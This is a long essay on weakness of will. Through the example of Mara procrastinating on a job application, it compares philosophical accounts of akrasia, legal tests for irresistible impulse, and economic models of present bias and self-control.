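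The strength of a desire can differ from how highly the person rates its object because the two depend on different things. A desire grows stronger when its object is close, when it is in view or vividly imagined, and when the person dwells on its attractions. None of these has to change how highly she rates the object. Mele distinguishes between the information a mental picture carries and its power to motivate. Mara might accurately picture the next video as mildly amusing and forgotten by morning. She uses that information in judging how to spend the evening, but her desire depends more on the thumbnail in front of her.

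Mele avoids the extreme that Hare and Bratman warned about, because on his view better judgements still come from evaluating what a person wants, and they usually guide what she does. A weaker principle from Michael Smith could also replace P2. Smith says that a person who judges that she should do something will either be motivated to do it or be practically irrational. This keeps the link between judgement and motivation as a standard that people can fail to meet, so Mara's evening no longer contradicts it.

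Another worry is that Mele's Mara seems less free than Davidson's. If a desire can overpower her verdict, she may have no control over what she does, and Gary Watson argues that akratic people are no more able to resist their desires than compulsive people are. Mele replies that few desires are irresistible, since people can usually weaken them by the methods he lists for resisting temptation. If Mara could have resisted by turning the laptop to hide the thumbnails, then her desire for the videos wasn't irresistible, even though it was the stronger one at nine o'clock.

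If she wants to watch videos more than anything else, it isn't obvious why she would want to do something that weakens that desire. A reasonable answer is that looking away from a thumbnail is much easier than writing for three hours. Her wish to finish might be too weak to get the application written but strong enough to get her to turn the laptop. Someone whose wish to finish is too weak even for that has no way to start.

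Mele also describes a boy, Alex, whose friend proposes that they become blood brothers by cutting their palms and shaking hands. Alex weighs his dislike of cutting himself against his reasons for doing it and judges it best to go ahead at once. He moves the knife towards his hand but stops when he sees it close to his skin. He hasn't changed his mind about what is best, and he is upset with himself for chickening out. Later he tries again without looking, and succeeds.

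The story is invented, so it is evidence only that such a case makes sense. Alex has the same reasons and the same verdict on both attempts, but the second time he looks away. His success shows that he could cut his palm without looking, not that he could have done it while watching the blade. Whether he was free to go ahead the first time therefore depends partly on whether he could have thought of looking away.

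### Breaking a resolution

Richard Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution, and he thinks that much of this debate is about something else. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he imagines a man who is convinced that he should stop eating meat but goes on eating it. The man is akratic whether or not he has resolved to stop. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to rare steaks, he is also weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits his inconsistency and has never intended to stop, Holton thinks that we would find him odd, and even blame him, but wouldn't call him weak-willed.

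The word "unreasonably" matters because keeping a resolution can also be a fault. Someone might resolve to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and be desperately thirsty after one. Holton would call her stubborn if she carried on. Alison McIntyre added that abandoning a resolution is weak-willed only if the desire that defeats it is of the kind the resolution was meant to defeat. If Mara resolves to write tonight however bored she gets, and then stops because her sister rings in tears, she has abandoned her resolution without being weak-willed.

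Mele replied that Holton had misdescribed how people use the phrase, and he used surveys to test this claim. One of his examples is Joe, a smoker who judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit by midnight. Asked whether this is his resolution, Joe says not yet, because he still has to decide to quit. If Joe never makes that decision and smokes through January, he has no resolution to break. Under Holton's definition he therefore isn't weak-willed, but it seems natural to say that he is. Unlike the cheerful meat-eater, Joe is at least struggling, and people may be responding to that.

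Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, concluded from further experiments that neither Mele nor Holton had been quite right. They suggest that the ordinary idea is a loose cluster, and that how well it fits a case depends on several factors. According to Beebe (2013), in *Weakness of will, reasonability, and compulsion*, the survey research as a whole suggests that people don't think of weakness of will only as acting against one's better judgement, and researchers have also looked at whether the action's moral goodness or badness matters. These findings partly support each side, but they concern what the phrase means and leave open how often people like Mara really act against their own verdict.

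### When the judgement gives way first

Holton argues in his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that temptation typically changes what a person judges best, and *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes how this happens. To reconsider a resolution seriously, a person has to suspend it, which Holton compares to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. Once the resolution is suspended, a strong desire can overwhelm her judgement, so that she acts against it. It can also corrupt her judgement, so that she does what she now thinks best but wouldn't have thought best when calmer. Or it can move her so fast that she never reaches a judgement.

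Only the first of these is akrasia. Suppose Mara opens the form at nine and feels dread. She reconsiders, and decides that a rushed application would be worse than none and that other jobs will come up. She watches videos until midnight. Then the dread lifts, she returns to her earlier judgement, and she says sincerely that she knew all along she should have been writing. But she never acted against the judgement she held at the time. If many evenings are like this, people knowingly fail to do what they judge best far less often than their own accounts suggest.

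Caplan would then be partly right about her. What she did at ten o'clock would show what she judged best at that time, but it would be a poor guide to what she judged best at six or at midnight.

Holton cites an experiment by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller as evidence that temptation affects judgement. Participants who concentrated on the benefits of holding out became more likely to give in, because under temptation they judged those benefits less valuable. This happened only when the two rewards were of broadly similar value. When the reward for holding out was much larger, concentrating on it seemed to strengthen people's resolve. A job is presumably worth much more to Mara than an evening of videos, so she is probably less likely to change her judgement than someone choosing between a good dessert and a slightly better night's sleep.

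Holton accepts that akrasia happens and doesn't claim that judgement always shifts. Neil Levy defends a more thorough version of the judgement-shift view, which Brains Blog describes as modelled on the way addiction disrupts the brain's dopamine system, and Tappolet lists him among those who deny that strict akrasia is possible. Sam is hard to fit into Levy's view. He says it would be best to abstain and then goes on drinking, so unless he is insincere or unable to stop, at least his next glass is akratic. Mele's account also gives a reason to expect some judgements to survive, since a nearby reward can strengthen a desire without changing how the person rates it.

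In the original story, Mara feels guilty while she watches, which suggests that she held to her verdict for at least part of the evening. She may have alternated between judging a video harmless as she clicked on it and regretting it two minutes later. A friend could ask her at ten o'clock what she thought she should be doing, but the question might bring the verdict back.

McIntyre points out that if akrasia is always irrational and a change of mind is not, someone about to give in has an incentive to persuade herself that giving in is best. McIntyre thinks that staying clear-headed while giving in is usually a lesser failing than this kind of self-persuasion. It also makes stopping easier. If Mara still thinks at eleven that she should be writing, she can close the videos without first having to argue herself out of an excuse.

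## The view that people are unable to do what they judge best

Most philosophers who think Mara acted freely assume that she could have closed the videos. In *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), Gary Watson argued that people like her can't. He accepted that they intentionally act against their better judgement, and denied only that they do so freely. If he is right, the inability model fits her evening.

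### Watson's argument

Watson describes a woman who takes another drink although it will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. Smith (2004), in *Rational Capacities*, quotes the three versions of her story that Watson distinguishes. In the first, she is reckless. She knows the risk and accepts it, so she acts on her own judgement. In the second, she is weak-willed and drinks against her better judgement. In the third, she is compulsive. She also drinks against her better judgement, but her desire is irresistible.

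People usually blame the reckless woman and the weak-willed woman but excuse the compulsive one. The natural justification is that the weak-willed woman could have resisted. Watson argues by elimination that she couldn't. With Mara in place of the drinker, and following the summary in *Self-control and Akrasia*, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose Mara could have resisted the videos. Then something must explain why she didn't.
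2. Perhaps she chose not to resist. But choosing not to act on her verdict would mean changing it, and then she is reckless rather than akratic.
3. Perhaps she resisted, but not hard enough. If she could have tried harder, something must explain why she didn't.
4. Perhaps she thought the extra effort wasn't worth it. That is a change of mind again.
5. Perhaps she misjudged how much effort she would need. That is a mistake about her situation, which is a different fault from akrasia.
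6. No explanation is left on which she kept her verdict and could have resisted. So she was unable to resist.

Alfred Mele would reject step 2, since on his view Mara can choose to keep watching because she wants to, while still judging that she should stop. Step 4 has the same problem, since she can think the extra effort worthwhile but not want to make it. Watson's argument depends on the assumption that choice follows better judgement, and cases like that of Sam, who drinks while insisting that it would be best to abstain, make that assumption doubtful.

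Watson defends step 2 on the grounds that free actions come from a person's evaluations, so someone whose choices don't follow her evaluations isn't governing herself. But in later work he distinguished self-government from having alternatives, which freedom also involves. Even if Mara wasn't governing herself at ten o'clock, she may still have had the alternative of writing. Her option set depends only on what alternatives she had, so this defence doesn't show that finishing was missing from it.

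### Falling short of normal self-control

If neither the weak-willed woman nor the compulsive woman could resist, Watson needs another way to tell them apart. Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, sets out Watson's answer. People normally acquire certain skills of resistance as they grow up, and we hold one another responsible for acquiring and maintaining them. Weak-willed people lack skills that they could and should have developed, while compulsive people have desires that they couldn't resist even with normal skills. Similarly, we blame a driver who crashes because he never learned to brake properly, even if he couldn't stop in time, but we don't blame a competent driver who hits black ice.

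On this account, whether Mara was weak-willed or compelled depends partly on other people. If everyone else had much less self-control, the same desire for videos would count as a compulsion, even though nothing about her had changed. This is awkward if the distinction is meant to describe her mind, but less so if it is meant to settle what we can fairly expect of her. *Weakness and compulsion* instead places the difference within the person, arguing that compulsive people, unlike weak-willed ones, don't desire to do what they do. That might be true of someone washing her hands for the fiftieth time, but it isn't true of Watson's compulsive drinker, who strongly desires the drink.

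Watson's account works best for someone who has never had much self-control. It is harder to apply to Mara if she usually sends her applications on time, because she then has roughly normal self-control, which is surely enough to close a video site. By Watson's definitions she would be neither weak-willed nor compelled, yet she failed. He could say that she lost her usual capacity for self-control that evening, but he would need evidence other than her failure.

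Many people will also find it unfair to blame someone for what she couldn't avoid at the time. Hieronymi defends Watson on this point. She points out that we usually learn to run faster or sing better because somebody demands more than we can yet do, and that a choir doesn't rewrite the score for each singer who can't reach a note. Moral demands would be unusual if they applied only to people who could already meet them. She grants that it would be absurd to make moral demands of a creature that couldn't form intentions or recognise other people as rational, but Mara can do both. If Hieronymi is right, we can blame Mara without thinking that she could have finished.

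### Capacities that people have and don't use

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith think Watson overlooks the possibility that Mara had the self-control she needed and failed to use it. Their 1994 paper *Philosophy and Commonsense* opens with John, who sets off to buy chocolate bars, as he has a hundred times before, knowing that so much chocolate is bad for him. Smith returns to the case in *Quelques énigmes concernant le contrôle de soi* (2000), where John says he knows he should control himself but can't, because he likes chocolate so much. Smith thinks this may be true, in which case John might need someone to take him to Chocoholics Anonymous. But John may instead be lying or deceiving himself, and then we can normally hold him responsible for what he eats.

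Watson would ask why John didn't use his self-control if he had it. Smith, in *Gary Watson*, replies that it is unreasonable to demand an answer. When we explain actions by beliefs and desires, we usually show that they made sense to the person. An irrational failure doesn't make sense to the person who fails, so we shouldn't expect this kind of explanation. There may be nothing to add except that John had the capacity, the situation called for it, and he failed to use it.

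But a man who lacks self-control and a man who fails to use it both eat the chocolate, so Smith has to explain how they differ. He starts with an easier case, which Hieronymi retells. John is in the middle of a philosophical argument when someone asks him a question he can't answer, although a good answer exists. In one version, he learns the answer that night from papers he reads at home. In another, it comes to him while he is driving home, and he thinks "Oh dear! Of course!" Smith calls the first man Ignorant John and the second Blanking John. He thinks only Blanking John could have answered at the time.

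Smith tries to explain this by comparing the actual conversation with possible ones that differ from it slightly. Perhaps Blanking John could have answered because only a small change was needed, whereas Ignorant John would have needed to know more. But suppose that Blanking John blanked because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain. Removing the scientist might be a bigger change than giving Ignorant John the knowledge he lacked. Smith therefore tries considering only the relevant properties of their brains. This fails too, as the case of Fluky John shows. The answer comes to him out of nowhere, and he is baffled that he thought of it. A tiny change in Ignorant John's brain might have given him the same lucky flash, but we wouldn't say he was able to answer because of that.

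Smith concludes that a capacity is evident only across many situations. If John were asked the question in different words, or ten minutes later, or were asked something closely related, Blanking John would get nearly all of these right, while Ignorant John and Fluky John would get them wrong. Smith adds that Blanking John's correct answers must have a common source in his brain, since a separate quirk behind each answer wouldn't amount to a capacity.

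We can likewise ask whether Mara would have started if the form had been on paper, the deadline had been an hour earlier, or she had taken her laptop to the kitchen. She had the capacity and didn't use it if she finishes in nearly all such variations, but she lacked it if she watches videos in nearly all of them, however sincerely she believed that she only had to begin. This seems a better test than threatening her with a gun, because it doesn't rely on her response to a single extreme incentive.

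But it doesn't explain why she failed on this particular evening. Hieronymi objects that Smith has shown only that success was possible, not that it was under the person's control. Suppose someone with a basically sound heart has a heart attack that she would not have had in most similar situations. By Smith's test she had the capacity not to have it, but the heart attack wasn't up to her. Blanking John is in an even worse position. Smith admits that explanations of such failures eventually stop at the fact that the person "simply blanked", with nothing more to say short of brain science. Hieronymi answers that if a failure is improbable and has no further explanation, the person had no means of avoiding it.

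Smith has a fair reply for brief lapses. A good typist sometimes hits the wrong key, and nobody concludes that she was unable to hit the right one or asks what motive she had. But Mara kept watching videos, on and off, for a whole evening while knowing what she should be doing. A lapse that lasts for hours and favours the more pleasant option throughout is unlikely to be a slip of this kind. Her strong desire to watch is the obvious explanation, and it doesn't require that she had changed her mind or was unable to stop. The idea of an unused capacity helps to describe what Mara could have done, but Mele's account does more to explain why she didn't do it.

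Kennett and Smith also face the puzzle that Mara raised for Mele, of why John would use his self-control if he wants chocolate more than anything else. They answer that exercising self-control needn't be an action. The right thought about his health might just occur to him and weaken the desire. Mele (1998) replies that people can also do something to resist at the time. Kennett and Smith's answer removes the puzzle but makes Hieronymi's objection harder to answer, since John has little more control over which thoughts occur to him than Blanking John has. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, thinks both accounts allow for too few kinds of self-control, and proposes a divided mind instead.

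### What "able" means

Watson and Smith disagree about Mara partly because "able" can mean several things. A traditional analysis, which goes back to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* of 1912, is simple:

> A person is able to do *x* if and only if she would do *x* if she chose to.

This account correctly implies that a paralysed man is unable to walk, because he would stay where he was even if he chose to walk. It also supports the choice model of Mara's evening. If she had chosen to write, her fingers would have moved and the words would have appeared, so she was able to write.

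In 1968 Keith Lehrer published a counterexample to this analysis. He imagines that someone offers him a bowl of sweets containing small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his arm, and he would take one if he chose to, so the analysis implies that he is able to. But he is unable to take one, because he can't bring himself to choose it.

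If Mara's dread of the form is like Lehrer's aversion, the fact that she would write if she chose to doesn't show that she is able to. We could also require that she be able to choose to write, but then the definition of "able" contains "able". If we apply the analysis again, we learn only that she would choose to write if she chose to choose to write, and Lehrer can ask whether she was able to make that choice.

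The analysis can also count people as unable to do things they are able to do. J. L. Austin describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He had chosen to hole it and tried to, so the analysis implies that he was unable. Yet a golfer who holes nearly every putt of that length is surely able to hole this one. Smith's test handles both cases better, because in nearly all similar situations Austin holes the putt and Lehrer leaves the red sugar balls in the bowl.

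Philosophers also distinguish a general ability from the ability to act now. A pianist on a train has the general ability to play, but she can't play now without a piano. Mara has the general ability to fill in forms, and probably to start boring tasks. She sent off a duller application last week, which is good evidence of a general ability, but the inability model is about what she could do at nine o'clock in the state she was in.

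We have to decide how much of that state to hold fixed when we say what a person can do. David Lewis said that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because he had the right sort of larynx. He also said that he couldn't speak it, because he had never learned the language. Both statements are true because "can" means that something is compatible with certain facts, and which facts matter depends on the conversation.

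If we hold fixed only that Mara has a working body, a laptop and enough education, then she could have finished, but saying so is no more informative than saying that Lewis can speak Finnish because he has a working larynx. If we instead hold fixed every detail of her mind, including the fact that no thought about her career moved her, then she probably couldn't have finished. But in that sense nobody could ever have acted differently, and Scott Alexander's claim about the itch had the same problem.

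A more useful meaning of "able" lies in between. We can hold fixed what Mara couldn't change at nine o'clock, such as how strong her dread was, how tired she was and which ways of resisting temptation she knew. Then we can vary smaller things, like where she happened to look or which part of the form she thought of first, and ask how often she gets started. If she almost never does, she was unable to start in a sense that matters for what she should plan and what others can ask of her. That may be true of some people who act against their better judgement, but Watson's argument doesn't show it is true of all of them.

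### Control that runs down

Watson needed a reason to think that a person with normal self-control might lose it for an evening, and Levy (2011) offers one in *Resisting ‘Weakness of the Will’*. He relies on a common division between fast, automatic thinking, which takes little effort, and slow, deliberate thinking, which draws on limited resources. A temptation automatically brings to mind an argument for giving in, usually that it would be pleasant. Recalling and applying the case against it takes deliberate thought. If earlier demands have run down their resources, people are sometimes unable to make that effort. They then accept the tempting argument and, for a while, judge that giving in is best.

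Watson had a different inability in mind. Watson's Mara still judges that she should write but can't act on that judgement, whereas Levy's Mara acts on her current judgement throughout the evening but can't maintain the judgement she made at six. Levy distinguishes this shift from an ordinary change of mind because it is brief, doesn't result from deliberation, and usually ends in regret once Mara's resources recover.

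Mara's guilt while she watches is still the obvious objection. Levy answers that people can be aware of a resolution and still make an exception for the present occasion. They can also say truthfully afterwards that they knew better, because people still know things when they aren't thinking about them. He thinks reports of judging an act wrong while doing it are unreliable, though he doesn't claim to have decisive evidence against them. That is reasonable as a general caution, but it would also apply to Mara's report that she was unable to start.

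Levy's evidence doesn't always support the word "unable" either. He reports that cash, or a prompt to think about one's values, can reduce the effect of depletion, though people are more depleted later. He infers that the mind still has resources but is saving them for emergencies. If Mara would have made the effort for money, she was probably able to make it. Depletion is also an odd explanation in her case, since she slept well. Large replications have also cast doubt on the experiments behind the idea.

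### Resisting two hundred urges

In *Addiction and Fallibility* (2018), Chandra Sripada argues that the mental processes that regulate urges are reliable but imperfect. A small chance of failure that hardly matters to someone with a few urges matters a great deal to an addict who has them all day. This argument from fallibility doesn't require an irresistible urge or a depleted resource.

Suppose a drinker who is trying to stay sober resists each urge with a probability of 99%, and that he has 200 urges in a month. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that he resists all of them is

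$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$$

So he has about a 13% chance of getting through the month without a lapse, even though anyone who watched him face a single urge would think his self-control was almost perfect. If his success rate were 99.9%, his chance would be 82%, and at 95% it would be about 1 in 28,500. A difference in self-control too small to notice on any one occasion can therefore lead to very different lives.

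The 13% figure assumes that the drinker's chance of resisting each urge is independent of whether he resisted the others. Suppose instead that he resists every urge in nine months out of ten, and in the tenth resists each one with a probability of only 90%. He still resists 99% of his urges overall, but he gets through about 90% of his months without a lapse, because his failures are clustered. Real failures probably cluster to some extent, since a bad week at work affects every urge that week.

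By Smith's test, the drinker with independent outcomes is able to resist each urge, because he succeeds in 99 out of 100 similar situations. But he is not able to stay sober for the month, just as a good typist is not able to type 200 pages without an error. A single success at gunpoint is therefore poor evidence that an addict could stop.

It is less clear whether the argument excuses the drink he eventually takes. He could have resisted that urge, in the same sense that Blanking John could have answered the question. If he knows he is fallible, he also has some control over how many urges he faces. Cutting them from 200 to 20 by staying away from bars would raise his chance of a sober month from 13% to 82%, even if he got no better at resisting them.

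The argument doesn't fit Mara nearly as well, because one video doesn't ruin an evening the way one drink ends a month of sobriety. If she felt 180 urges to watch a video, one a minute for three hours, and gave in to 1% of them, she would watch about two videos and still send the application. She would lose the whole evening only if she gave in repeatedly, or if she were much worse at stopping a video than at not starting one.

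### Irresistible impulses in court

Lawyers have long struggled to distinguish an impulse that a person couldn't resist from one that he merely didn't resist. The M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, excused a defendant whose mental disease kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. They did not excuse someone who knew that an act was wrong but couldn't stop himself. Some American courts later added an irresistible impulse test for such people. In an influential 1887 version, Alabama's supreme court held that a defendant could escape conviction if mental disease had destroyed his power to choose between right and wrong and had caused the crime.

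One way to apply the test was to ask whether the defendant would have committed the crime with a policeman at his elbow. This is a milder version of Caplan's gun example and has a similar weakness, because a man who waits until the policeman has gone may have shown only that he could delay the crime.

The English courts considered the problem again in 1960, in the appeal of Patrick Byrne, who had strangled a young woman. Doctors testified that he had violent sexual impulses that he found very difficult or impossible to control. The court reduced his conviction from murder to manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility, which could cover difficulty in controlling an impulse as well as complete inability. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, said that the step from "he did not resist his impulse" to "he could not resist his impulse" was "incapable of scientific proof". He left juries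 to approach the question with common sense.

Common sense might mean asking what jurors could expect of a normal person, which is close to Watson's standard, or how often the defendant had resisted similar impulses, as Smith's account suggests. A long record of resisting them would be good evidence of a general capacity for self-control, but a jury also has to decide whether he could have used it on the night of the crime.

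American law became stricter about the insanity defence after a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity in 1982 for shooting President Reagan. The American Psychiatric Association advised against relying on tests of self-control, and wrote that the line between an irresistible impulse and an impulse not resisted was probably "no sharper than that between twilight and dusk". In 1984 Congress limited the federal defence to defendants who, because of a severe mental disease or defect, couldn't appreciate what they were doing or that it was wrong, so a defendant can no longer plead insanity in federal court only because he was unable to stop.

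## Present and future selves in conflict

Courts ask whether a defendant could have stopped when he acted. Economists who model self-control usually start earlier, when a person makes a plan, and ask why she later abandons it. At six o'clock Mara plans to spend the evening on her application, but at nine she is watching videos. The models below treat Mara at six and Mara at nine as two decision-makers with different preferences. Some models add another decision-maker who constrains the others.

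### The man who distrusts his future behaviour

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a man who has a fixed stock of something to consume over his life and gives less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. The man works out the best way to spread his consumption, and Strotz asks whether he will still follow this plan next year if everything turns out as he expected.

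A person will keep to his plan if he discounts at a constant rate, meaning each extra year of delay shrinks a pleasure by the same percentage. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same to him in 1956 as in 1957. With any other pattern, the weights shift as the dates approach, and he revises the plan even though he has learned nothing new. Strotz thinks most people are born with a pattern that overvalues whatever is closest. They resolve to start saving next month, or to give up drinking after the weekend.

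Strotz says that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". The present self decides what to do now. It can influence later selves by removing their options or attaching penalties to them, but they can't influence it. A person who knows this has two strategies. One is to precommit, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz did this too when he had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. The other is to plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. The model has no room for resolute choice, in which a person sticks to a plan because they adopted it, since each self does whatever is best by the weights it currently gives to the present and future.

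Mara's failure is therefore a choice from her position at nine o'clock, since she could write but prefers the videos. Strotz treats a plan that a person will later disobey as unattainable, much like one he can't afford. On this view, unless Mara can bind herself at six o'clock, an evening of writing isn't among her options then, even though she will be able to write during each hour when it comes.

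The forum post *Akrasia as a collective action problem* compares failing to do what one knows is right to pollution. If a woman called Maud gets up at six, the Maud who hears the alarm bears all the discomfort, and the Mauds of the rest of the day share the benefits. The analogy explains why these failures so often favour the pleasant option, because the self who decides is also the one who would have to suffer.

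### Four Saturdays

Economists now use the term present bias for giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now, so that a person reverses her plans when their moment comes. The usual formula for how she values her life from period $t$ onwards is

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

Here $u_t$ is how good or bad period $t$ is for her, $\delta$ is a constant discount factor, and $\beta$ is the bias. If $\beta$ is 1, she discounts at a constant rate and keeps to her plans. If $\beta$ is ½, everything later than now counts half as much as it otherwise would, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years.

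In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), nearly everyone asked in February would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April arrives, most people are inclined to put the work off. Leaving $\delta$ aside, a person in February weighs the two options as $7\beta$ and $8\beta$, and so prefers seven hours whatever the value of $\beta$. On 1 April the weights are 7 and $8\beta$, so anyone with a $\beta$ below ⅞ will postpone.

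What she does also depends on whether she foresees her own bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who foresee their bias "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". Their main example is a woman who goes to the cinema every Saturday and has to miss one of the next four films to write a report. The films get better each week, so she would lose 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of enjoyment, depending on which one she misses. The report brings the same delayed reward whenever she writes it, so only these losses matter when comparing the weeks.

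The woman without the bias compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report on the first Saturday. For the other two women, $\beta$ is ½.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Naive: expected cost of waiting | Naive: decision | Sophisticated: expected cost of waiting | Sophisticated: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | Waits | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | Waits |
| Second | 5 | ½ × 8 = 4 | Waits | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | Writes |
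| Third | 8 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | Waits | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | Would wait |
| Fourth | 13 | No choice | Writes | No choice | Would write |

Each week the naive woman wrongly expects to write the report the following Saturday, and she ends up missing the best film.

The sophisticated woman reasons backwards from the last Saturday. She knows that on the third she would compare 8 with 6.5 and put the report off. If she waited on the second Saturday, she would therefore end up writing on the fourth, a loss of 6.5 even at half weight, compared with 5 for writing at once. So she will write on the second Saturday, and because she knows this, she can safely watch the mediocre film on the first.

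Foresight helps her here, but it can also do harm. Suppose she instead has a coupon for just one of the four films, so the reward is immediate. Someone without the bias waits for the best film. The naive woman plans to do the same but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 now is worth more to her than half of 13. The sophisticated woman foresees this, so on the second Saturday she would compare 5 now with half of 8 and use the coupon. She foresees that too, so she has little reason to hold out on the first Saturday. She compares 3 now with half of 5 and goes to the mediocre film.

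Present bias alone doesn't make anyone akratic. If $\beta$ is part of Mara's judgement, she thinks at nine o'clock that watching is best, and the formula describes the kind of temporary change of mind that Holton thinks is common. But the economist George Akerlof treats procrastination as a sort of illusion, in which today's costs seem larger than they are by the person's own true preferences. On this reading, Mara gives the future its full weight all evening when she judges what is best, but only half when she chooses, so she is akratic in the way that Mele describes. Her guilt while she watches favours the second reading, but the formula predicts the same behaviour on both.

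### A planner and many doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, a working paper that preceded their 1981 article, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) argue that Strotz left out the conflict itself. At three in the afternoon, a man may want fish for dinner, though he will want meat when he sits down to eat. If he shops at three, it isn't obvious that he should buy fish, because nothing makes his afternoon preference the right one. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good. He would be wise to phone in his order at three, because he himself regards his preference at the table as a mistake.

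Their model therefore has two kinds of self, doers and a planner. Each period has one doer, who controls that period's spending and cares about nothing else. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against a lifetime's income and spend it all. The planner cares about how all the doers fare but never spends anything directly. They say Strotz's person amounts to a set of doers without a planner, except that these doers care somewhat about one another.

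The planner can influence a doer in two ways. He can impose rules that shrink the doer's options, such as buying an annuity or refusing ever to borrow. He can also change what the doer wants, which Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of as guilt. Guilt makes a doer consume less, but it also reduces his enjoyment of what he does consume. The planner adds guilt only until the harm to today's doer outweighs the gain to later ones, so some overspending remains even when the planner does as well as possible.

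Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank who hires a loan officer. The owner used to interview applicants, which worked better than a scoring formula alone. The officer is just as skilled, but he doesn't bear the losses on bad loans, so the owner may do better to make him follow the formula. A person might likewise keep a crude rule that she knows is sometimes wrong. Shefrin and Thaler use this to explain why many students turn down subsidised loans at 3% interest, even though they could have put the money in a savings account at a profit. The example gives their explanation some support, but students who couldn't be bothered with the forms would also turn the loans down.

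The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining its award of the economics prize to Thaler, says self-control problems prevent people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work out what those plans are. That makes the failure sound like an inability. It is close to one for the planner, since the doer controls the evening, but the doer is making a choice, and not a bad one by his standards. So we can't use the model to determine whether Mara could have finished until we decide whether she is the planner or the doer. The model fits her guilt better than Strotz's does. She watches on and off and doesn't enjoy it much, as a doer would if the planner had made him feel guilty, but not guilty enough to stop.

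### Paying for restraint

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, give the far-sighted self more direct power. In each period, a short-run self acts on what it wants at that moment, but a patient long-run self can first change those wants. Doing so carries a "self-control cost", the unpleasantness or effort of resisting a temptation, which a person can accept if the stakes are high enough.

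In a simple version, the strain of restraint is proportional to the pleasure the person gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening of videos is worth 10 to Mara and an evening of writing is worth 2, apart from its later benefits. Writing means giving up 8. If the strain is half as large as that loss, it takes away a further 4, so she will write only if the later benefits are worth more than 12. Without the strain, anything above 8 would be enough. If the benefits are worth 10, she watches videos, but she would have written if the videos had been easier to resist.

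The failure here is a choice by the long-run self, who could have exercised restraint but decided it wasn't worth the effort. Mara would always write if the prize were large enough. If restraint takes more effort when the mind is busy, the model also accounts for experiments in which people find temptations harder to resist while their minds are busy with something else. Fudenberg and Levine argue that this evidence requires relaxing the axioms of Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, which the basic version of their own model satisfies.

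Inserting extra moments between decisions, in which nobody did anything, changed the predictions of earlier models of this type. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) removes this problem by having the short-run self look a little way ahead. It also adds a mental resource that depends on recent restraint and affects how hard further restraint is. Levy's depletion theory has a similar resource, but he thinks people who have run it down are sometimes unable to resist, whereas in Fudenberg and Levine's model restraint only becomes harder or easier.

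This long-run self may never act against its better judgement. If Mara's judgement already takes the effort of restraint into account, then she judges it best to watch videos this evening. If she judges that she should write however hard it is to resist the videos, we still need to know why the long-run self didn't make that effort.

### Bargaining with one's later selves

People also resist temptation without outside help. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks they do it by treating the present choice as a test case, and he calls the resulting resolutions personal rules. If Mara takes tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on similar nights, she has those nights at stake too.

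Suppose on any evening watching videos gives her 6 units of value immediately, while writing gives her 10 later. She counts all future value at half the weight of immediate value. Ainslie uses a smoother discount curve, but the reasoning is similar.

- *Tonight alone.* Videos are worth 6 and writing is worth 5, so she watches.
- *A future evening, seen from tonight.* Videos are worth 3 and writing is worth 5, so she hopes she will write.

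Watching tonight gains her 1. But each future evening she spends writing instead of watching is worth 2 to her now. With ten evenings ahead, she should write tonight if watching would lower her chance of writing on each of them by more than 5 percentage points.

Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. If they expect to play again, each has a reason to cooperate, because cheating now can end the cooperation. Each evening's Mara would most like to watch videos herself and have all the later Maras write. She resists watching because a lapse would make her less confident that they will write.

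On Ainslie's account, tonight's Mara loses something as soon as she gives in. She already cares about the later evenings, at half weight, and she now has less reason to expect them to go well. This immediate loss answers the objection that cooperation in a repeated game depends on retaliation, and that tomorrow's Mara can't retaliate because tonight's Mara will have enjoyed her videos and be out of reach. Tomorrow's Mara doesn't have to hold a grudge either, because she has less reason to resist if she expects her successors to give in.

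That seems to meet the objection about punishment, but it leaves a harder one. A lapse might only reveal how weak Mara's will is, in which case avoiding the lapse wouldn't make her will any stronger. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, describe how a lapse could itself do harm. In their model, people don't accurately remember what they felt, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A lapse tonight then lowers Mara's confidence in her willpower next week, which gives her less reason to hold out.

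A rule of this kind works only if Mara can tell a lapse from a legitimate exception. "No videos until the application is sent" makes a lapse obvious, whereas "not too many videos" lets her count each one as harmless. Stopping work on the application because her sister rings in tears sets no precedent for stopping when she is bored.

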